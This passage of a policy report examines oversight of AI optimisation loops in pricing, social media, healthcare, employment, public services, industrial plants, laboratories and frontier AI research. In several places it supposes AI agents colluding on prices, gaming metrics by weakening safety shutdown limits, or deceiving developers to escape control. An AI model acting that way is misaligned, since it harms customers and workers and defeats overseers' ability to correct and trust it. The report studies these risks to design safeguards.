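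There is also some evidence from real markets. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research on petrol stations in which pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. Keppo and colleagues say the same research, on German stations, found an effect only where all local competitors had adopted the software. Reduced competition explains this pattern better than accurate demand prediction does. But the researchers had to infer from price changes which stations used the software, and the result doesn't show that language models would have the same effect.

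### RealPage and the new pricing laws

American antitrust law generally requires an agreement before high prices count as illegal collusion. Two agents that learn separately to avoid a price war may therefore do the same damage as a cartel without breaking the law. In the main American cases, competitors used the same software or shared data, which is closer to an agreement.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters began suing the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because the case settled, it does not establish how courts would treat similar software.

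RealPage also settled with the US Justice Department, agreeing not to use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents and to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues see their data experiment as support for restricting shared information. The support is indirect, because they limited only one seller's data, and that data concerned past prices rather than confidential business records.

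State cases against RealPage continue. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. may still seek fines and court orders, although the renters' settlements bar claims on behalf of residents. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that other states argue their claims survive the company's deal with the Justice Department.

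New York went further and banned software that "recommends rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease ..." (quoted in Newsday). The law, Section 340-b, took effect in December 2025, and Multifamily Dive describes it as the first statewide ban of its kind. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech by restricting lawful advice.

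A federal judge has since blocked enforcement of part of the law while the case continues. The judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win on its free-speech claim (Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). New York has asked the court to reverse the order, and RealPage opposes the request (Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

California's AB 325 covers all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. Since January 2026 it has banned using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forcing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. It's unclear whether two shops share a common pricing algorithm if each sets up its own agent on the same language model. Even if they do, whoever brings a case would still have to prove an agreement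 or coercion.

A separate New York law requires sellers who base prices on personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that a federal court dismissed a challenge to the law. Customers learn from the notice how the price was set, but not whether using their data made it higher.

### What should a pricing agent's owner record and test?

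If an agent rewrites its pricing instructions every day, its owner should keep every version. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, changing a few words in the instructions changed prices substantially. A loop that selects instructions by profit could therefore settle on the more harmful wording, which leads to higher prices, even if nobody asked for it. But it might not, because when the two shops used different instructions, the one with lower prices earned more than its rival.

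The owner of a pricing agent should test it again whenever its model, goal, instructions or competitor data change. The owner could run the agent against copies of itself and against other agents, then cut one seller's price and see whether the others punish that seller. But *Learning to Charge More* warns that tests for punishment can miss other ways algorithms keep prices high. The test should therefore also compare prices with the competitive level, which researchers can calculate exactly in a simulated market.

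In a real market, the shop can't use its own profits to measure the harm from collusion, because collusion raises them. A competition authority could compare margins across many shops before and after they adopt pricing agents. The authority would need to know when each shop adopted its agent and when the shop made major changes to it, but the pricing laws described above don't require shops to report either.

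### When people click on what they don't want

Social media platforms have a different problem with their metrics, because what people click on can differ from what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). About 800 users installed a browser extension that collected two sets of posts: the first posts in their normal feed, which Twitter ranked by expected engagement, and the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Each user then rated both sets, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of the two.

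In the engagement feed, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of political posts in the engagement feed and 38% in the chronological one. Users slightly preferred the engagement feed's posts overall, but not its political posts. Engagement was therefore a fair proxy for users' preferences for most of what Twitter showed them, but a poor one for political posts.

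The researchers also ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side. Ranking posts by survey answers instead of clicks can therefore reduce one problem and create another. The study covers only one platform, whose algorithm has changed since, and it doesn't measure the effects of months of use.

### One audit a year

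The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms look for harms of this kind. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must:

- assess each year whether their services, including their recommendation systems, create serious risks to matters such as elections, children or mental health;
- make a new assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks;
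- take reasonable steps to reduce the risks;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers access to data.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA). In January 2026, it extended an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, to examine whether the company had properly assessed the risks of its recommendation system. The investigation covers X's planned switch to a system based on Grok, a language model. In February, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. This preliminary view shows that the Commission is willing to examine the design of a feed as well as illegal posts.

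An annual audit is slow compared with an optimisation loop. YouTube's agents ran roughly 100 experiments a week, or about 5,200 between audits. Most never reached users, but an auditor could still spend months examining a system that the platform has already replaced. The duty to assess important new features helps with a large change such as X's, but a long series of small changes might never trigger it. As in trading, a platform could compare its current system with the last one it fully assessed, and reassess when the two differ too much.

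The platform should also record every change to the formula that defines a good recommendation. One of YouTube's agents rewrites that formula, so an auditor who sees only the final ranking code could miss the most important decision.

Measuring the harm need not be expensive. A platform could leave a random group of users on an older feed for several months and survey them alongside users of the current one. Suppose half of the first group say that the feed is good for them. Detecting a fall to 45% in the other group, by the usual statistical standards, would take about

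*n* = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

answers from each group. An outside body should choose the questions and keep the answers away from the loop, as with any held-out test.

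## What oversight do medicine, employment and public services need?

Medicine, employment and public services all use scores as proxies for what they need to know about a person, such as how much care a patient needs, how good an applicant would be at a job, or whether a claimant is entitled to a benefit. They find out late, if at all, whether a score was right. A hospital may need years to learn whether it gave extra care to the right patients, while a platform can survey its users within months. An employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked.

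Errors also tend to affect some groups more than others. Suppose a benefits office's program makes mistakes on 2% of claims from people with regular jobs, who are 90% of claimants, and on 20% of claims from people with irregular work. If an agent makes a change that cuts the error rate to 1% for regular workers but raises it to 25% for irregular workers, the overall rate falls from 3.8% to 3.4%, so the loop keeps the change. A separate limit on each group's error rate would block the change.

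### When cost stood in for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software scored patients and automatically put forward the top 3%. It referred others with above-average scores to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

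At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software didn't use race. Its makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions understated their need. They probably cost less because they faced more barriers to getting care.

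To measure the gap, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working model achieved that figure. The researchers also trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted:

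| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An optimisation loop scored on total cost would have rejected the last model, because it is the worst of the three by that metric. A held-out test on new patients' costs would have rejected it too. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that conventional validity checks would have approved cost as a proxy.

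The doctors corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from each score level. That difference could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

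A hospital can check whether a target is biased before it lets an agent optimise for it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared three targets using only 1,024 patients and identified the least biased one. The hospital still has to come up with a better target to include in the comparison.

### Changes planned in advance

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device. Its maker normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make even weekly updates impractical. A December 2022 law lets the maker instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without another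 review.

The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says the plan should have three parts:

- A description of modifications, which specifies each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it must also say whether software will make the updates automatically or people will be involved.
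- A modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, test and install each change, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The current version, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps these parts. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

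For example, the maker of a program that looks for lung tumours could plan to retrain it on new scans from the same type of scanner. It would install the new version only if that version found at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms, on a separate set of scans. The FDA wants the test data to be independent of the training data and generally to come from different sites. The maker probably couldn't use the plan to extend the program to children's scans. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans don't suit new patient populations, fixes for safety problems or changes that may need new clinical data.

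An agent that may rewrite any line of code doesn't fit this system easily, because a device maker can't describe a change in advance if it doesn't know what the agent will change. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* also quotes the FDA's draft guidance for all devices, which says a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications".

The plan might allow a narrower loop, in which the agent tries thousands of ways to retrain the tumour program on past scans but the maker installs only the kind of change the plan describes. The protocol covers retraining methods, so it would have to describe the agent's search as well. The maker would also need fresh test scans for each release, or the versions the agent selects would gradually become tailored to the old ones.

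The guidance allows fully automatic updates, but nobody had used this option when the FDA published the 2024 version. Healthcare Dive quotes an FDA official saying the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. Regulators therefore have little experience to draw on when an agent redesigns a model, which is a much more complex change than retraining a fixed model on new data.

The law also keeps a series of small changes to one device from lowering the standard for later ones. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

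The FDA has recently loosened its oversight of some software whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. That is reasonable if clinicians do check, but the doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study mostly followed the score even though they had extra information about each patient.

### Software that manages workers

Employers face a problem similar to that of using healthcare costs to measure need. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can reflect racial and gender bias. An agent that predicted those ratings more accurately would also reproduce their bias more accurately.

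The risk is greater when software also assigns the work. Suppose a delivery app lets an agent change how it allocates orders, and the metric is deliveries per hour. The agent could improve the metric by giving fewer orders to couriers who often arrive late. Some of those couriers are careless, but others are late because they slow down on icy roads or have a disability, and they would lose income too.

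The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates this kind of management. Platforms must:

- tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and warn them before making changes that affect their working conditions;
- have a person take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm;
- give written reasons for such decisions and answer a worker's request for a review within two weeks;
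- evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved;
- avoid using some kinds of data altogether, such as data on workers' emotions or private conversations.

The duty to warn workers would probably restrict an optimisation loop the most. If an agent changed the pay formula every night, the platform would have to send a new notice every day. It could instead let the agent search on past data and release one reviewed change a month.

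The rule that a person must make the most serious decisions is easier to undermine. If the agent sends a courier hardly any orders, the effect is close to a dismissal, without anyone having decided on one. This may count as equivalent harm, but only if somebody notices the pattern. After each change, the platform should therefore check how many workers have lost a large part of their income, and who they are.

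EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) reported in August that progress across the EU had been slow. The main parts of the Czech law were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps. If a country is late, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

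Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has narrowed to the legal question of who counts as an employee. That question matters a great deal for pay and sick leave, but what an agent may do depends more on the rules on algorithms.

### How English hospitals met their targets

People game metrics too. In the early 2000s, the British government set strict targets for English hospitals and ambulance services, published ratings of their performance, and put managers who failed at risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

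Some of the improvement came from gaming the targets. The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the building, so some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them in time. Ambulance services had to reach the most urgent cases within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had altered recorded times to meet this target. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

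An optimisation loop could also find the ambulance trick, but starting the clock when the ambulance arrives would prevent it. The Bristol case is harder to prevent because the metric left out follow-up care. Whoever sets a target should ask which other patients need the same staff and appointments, and measure what happens to them too.

The targets probably did some good, but weak auditing made it impossible to tell how much of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hood suggested making the measurements less predictable, so that hospitals couldn't prepare for them. A held-out test works for a similar reason.

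### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, often a year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income.

Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's annual earnings were 13 × A$1,500 = A$19,500, an average of A$750 over 26 fortnights. The program would count A$750 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits, although the student earned nothing in those fortnights. The student would then have to disprove this, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, or face a debt.

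The scheme raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In July 2023, a royal commission called it "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. The commission recommended giving people affected by automated decisions a clear way to get them reviewed, letting independent experts examine the rules, and having a public body audit such systems.

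Robodebt used a fixed rule and no AI, but its metric would be just as dangerous if an AI agent optimised for it. The government wanted savings, and a debt counted towards them whether the person owed the money or had just failed to disprove it. An agent rewarded for money recovered could learn to pursue people who were unlikely to appeal. A safer metric would count only money that people really owed, estimated by having caseworkers check a random sample of debts against payslips. Counting successful appeals would not be enough to measure errors, because many people with false debts never appeal.

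### When the AI Act's duties will apply

The EU's AI Act classes many of these systems as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and, under Article 14, make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

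| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, managing workers, education or access to public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Discrimination and data protection laws apply throughout.

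It isn't clear when a loop's small edits add up to a significant change, and trading firms have the same problem with material changes. The AI Act offers a partial answer for systems that continue to learn after release. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned it and documented it in the original one. Like the FDA's plans, this rule suits scheduled retraining better than an agent's open-ended edits.

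The exemption could also discourage companies from fixing old tools. Suppose a company finds in 2028 that its old hiring tool predicts supervisors' biased ratings. The Act's new duties may all apply if the company redesigns the tool to predict something fairer, but none apply if it leaves the tool alone.

### Does slow approval cost lives?

The main argument against strict approval is that people suffer while they wait for improvements. If an update to the tumour program would catch 100 more cancers a month, doctors would miss or delay 600 diagnoses during a six-month review. Regulators accept part of this argument. The FDA says its change plans would often be the "least burdensome" approach for makers, and the EU gave rising costs as one reason for its postponement.

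But a review also stops harmful updates, so the right choice depends on how common they are and how long they would otherwise go unnoticed. Let *p* be the chance that an update is harmful, *D* the length of the review, and *T* the time it would take to discover the harm without a review. If a good update helps as many people each month as a bad one hurts, and the review catches every bad update, then reviewing does more good than harm when

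*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *T*).

| Length of review | Time to discover harm without it | Review is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 33% |
| 6 months | 5 years | 9% |
| 2 weeks | 1 year | 4% |
| 2 weeks | 5 years | 0.8% |

The argument against slow reviews is therefore strongest for changes whose effects appear quickly, such as the wording of appointment reminders. It is much weaker for a score used to decide who gets care, because the harm may take years to appear. In practice, reviews also miss some bad updates, which weakens the case for them. But the measured gains of the candidates a loop selects tend to be too high, so people often lose less by waiting than the company estimates.

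Planning changes in advance shortens *D* without removing the test. Regulators could also let a company return to its last authorised version immediately, so that waiting for approval doesn't prolong harm.

In public services, skipping a test before launch can cost more than delaying the launch to run it. Australia had to refund about A$750 million to people who had paid Robodebt debts. Checking a few hundred debts against real payslips before the launch would have cost a tiny fraction of that.

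## What oversight do industrial plants, laboratories and AI developers need?

At industrial plants, laboratories and AI developers, checks have to come before the action because a single trial may do permanent harm. A chemical company can't undo an explosion, a laboratory can't recall a germ that has escaped, and an AI developer can't take back a model once thieves have copied it. By contrast, a government can refund money that it collected by mistake.

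### Cooling data centres and buildings

Some of the best-documented optimisers in industry control cooling equipment. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, which operators applied by hand. The operators found this too much work, so by 2018 the software was controlling the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that, compared with past performance, cooling was 12% more energy-efficient when direct control began and about 30% more efficient nine months later.

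Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. An action then has to pass several checks:

1. The software drops any action whose effects it can't predict confidently.
2. It checks the remaining actions against limits that the operators have set.
3. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action again, against its own limits.
4. If the software breaks a limit anyway, or an operator switches it off, the plant goes back to its ordinary rules.

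Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings than it might have allowed, which gave up some savings for safety.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the new controller and the ordinary one ran the plant on alternate days. The new one used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the building. These savings are smaller than Google's 30% but better established, because the 30% comes from a comparison with earlier years.

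The controller considers about 100,000 combinations of settings at a time. It keeps a combination only if, for every sensor reading with an upper limit,

predicted reading + *α* × uncertainty ≤ limit.

The uncertainty is how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, and *α* sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 7.5°C, the networks predict 7.0°C with an uncertainty of 0.3°C, and *α* is 2. The prediction plus *α* times the uncertainty is 7.6°C, so the controller rejects the setting even though the prediction is within the limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control returns to the ordinary system when no action is safe.

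The 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the sensor readings were hard to write down, because the building managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too.

A network could also score well on prediction despite a serious fault. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so a network could predict energy use well from the sensor readings without using the settings it was supposed to choose. The team found this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

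The survey describes the 2022 work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The Japanese company Yokogawa says its learning software ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days in 2022, and that the plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023. None of these systems used a language model that could rewrite its own controller. If a company gave an agent that power, it would have to keep the limits and the second check where the agent couldn't edit them.

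### Safety systems that the optimiser can't adjust

A mistake in a cooling plant usually leaves a building too warm, but in industries such as chemicals and oil, a mistake could cause a fire or a toxic leak. Companies in these industries follow IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems. Its central principle is that the equipment that shuts a plant down should be independent of the equipment that runs it. For example, if the pressure in a tank gets too high, a separate sensor and controller close a separate valve, even if the main control system has failed.

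An optimiser must not be able to adjust a plant's emergency shutdown system, because doing so would nearly always improve the optimiser's score. Shutdowns reduce output, so if an agent raised the pressure at which the plant shuts down, output would go up, and nothing would look wrong until a real emergency.

The optimiser can also make the plant more dangerous without touching the safety system. Suppose the pressure reaches the shutdown point once every ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100. An accident then happens on average once every 10 × 100 = 1,000 years. If the optimiser runs the plant closer to the limit and the pressure reaches the shutdown point every year, the average falls to 100 years. The company should therefore use emergency shutdowns as a guardrail metric and stop the loop if their number rises.

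A physical lock is safer than a software permission. In 2017, attackers broke into a Saudi petrochemical plant and loaded their own code onto its safety controllers. Investigators found that somebody had left a key switch in the position that allowed reprogramming. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, so nobody was hurt.

Electricity grids, whose operators already use optimisers, need the same separation. In American electricity markets, a program calculates the cheapest mix of power stations every five minutes, within limits meant to keep the grid running if any one line or power station fails. Certified operators supervise the grid, and separate relays disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second. An agent could safely look for cheaper schedules on past data, as long as it can't change the limits or the relays.

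The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, with duties that now start in December 2027. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. An optimiser built to cut costs doesn't fit that description, so the high-risk rules might not cover it, even though it could push the grid closer to its limits every day.

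### Screening a laboratory's objectives and orders

A small change to an objective can make a useful laboratory loop dangerous. Researchers at a small American drug company used a model to design possible medicines, with a score that normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they changed the score to reward toxicity instead. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that within six hours the model had proposed 40,000 molecules above their threshold for predicted toxicity, including known chemical weapons.

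The researchers made none of the molecules. Some would probably have been harmless, because predicted toxicity is only a proxy for actual toxicity. Making a real weapon also takes skill, as well as materials that governments control. But an optimisation loop that also runs robots and orders supplies does some of that work.

The laboratory should therefore have someone outside the project check what the objective rewards and penalises before the search starts. It should then lock the objective and require a new review for any change. A reviewer who reads only the agent's code could easily miss the problem, since the search works the same way whether the score rewards or penalises a given property.

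A program can check that an agent's proposed experiments are feasible, as OpenAI and Ginkgo's did, but people should also review them for safety, as they did at Chalmers. The agent should have no accounts with suppliers, so that every order for DNA or chemicals goes through a person or program that the agent can't influence.

Companies that make DNA to order are another point of control. Many compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but the rules are patchy:

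- In the United States, a 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, an executive order told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline.
- Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but following it is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a planned Biotech Act.

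Screening software also needs updating as AI improves. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in a study led by Microsoft, found that some screening programs missed harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The updated programs caught most of them but still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. A laboratory that runs a loop should choose a supplier that screens orders and also check its own orders.

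### When does a company count its research as automated?

AI developers can use agents to improve AI, and progress could accelerate if a company automates all its research. Three leading companies have set thresholds for automated research in their safety frameworks. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

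| Company | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security research, full logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, and public reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Stronger security |
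| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
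| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

Anthropic's standard of doubled progress requires two years' normal progress in one. If AI normally improved ninefold in a year, measured by the increase in computing power that would bring the same gain, it would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

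OpenAI's framework comes closest to an automatic stop, although the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's measures don't include a pause. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does promise to delay development until there is a strong safety argument, but only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or that all its competitors can make one too.

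Anthropic has since declared its threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the declaration is about the direction of the company's research.

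The decision shows how hard such a threshold is to measure. In February, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of the tests had become too easy for its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August, it put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish that figure from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

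Forecasts let a company act earlier, because by the time a new model's scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check forecasts they can't see, and Zinner notes that the material Anthropic kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models.

Some of the planned measures are under way. Anthropic (2026) reports that its security research projects had started by April. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. This access would help with the hidden evidence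 if the evaluators can publish what they find.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bill as part of a shift by states towards transparency and away from liability. A developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from its internal use of its models, and must follow the plan. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

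The rule on internal use matters for automated research because agents may work inside a company for months before the public sees the model. But California can't reject a weak plan or order a company to stop.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way for makers of the most capable general models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must define in advance how much risk they will accept, including the risk of losing control of a model, and must hold a model back if its risk is higher. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking them.

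In the United States, six companies have agreed to a White House accord that Semafor calls nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post from December 2026, gives the dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

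Congress is considering binding rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, seven weeks after its discussion draft was published. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version of the bill with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

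| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would deal with automated research most directly. Requiring approval before release does little about a model that a company uses only internally to build the next one. But most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. By then, a company that doubled its rate of progress on the day the Act passed would have made three years of progress at its old rate.

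Oversight also depends on how the rules define a reportable incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the earlier federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. Such a case may be the best early warning that automated research is going wrong.

### Should limits on AI development be binding?

The best argument for binding limits is competition between developers. Anthropic used to promise to meet its safety standards whatever its rivals did. It says it dropped that promise because, if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A law could make all developers slow down together. Companies can also change their own promises, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants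 legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

Opponents reply that nobody knows how to write the limit. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. He prefers independent verifiers. A regulator may also lack the staff to enforce a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that requiring government tests before release is only as effective as the agency's capacity to do them, though with about five leading companies, the government could do the tests itself. Slowing down would delay useful discoveries, and companies in countries without a limit could catch up.

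A federal law could weaken protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework so far but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The December proposals avoid that problem.

Measurement is difficult, which is a good reason not to rely on a numerical speed limit alone. The limit would itself be a metric, and a company could stay under it by delaying tests or leaving its best internal model out of them. It is easier to enforce duties that an inspector can check, such as keeping complete logs, protecting models from theft and letting outside evaluators in. The government could reserve the power to stop a training run or an internal deployment for cases where inspections find a serious danger.

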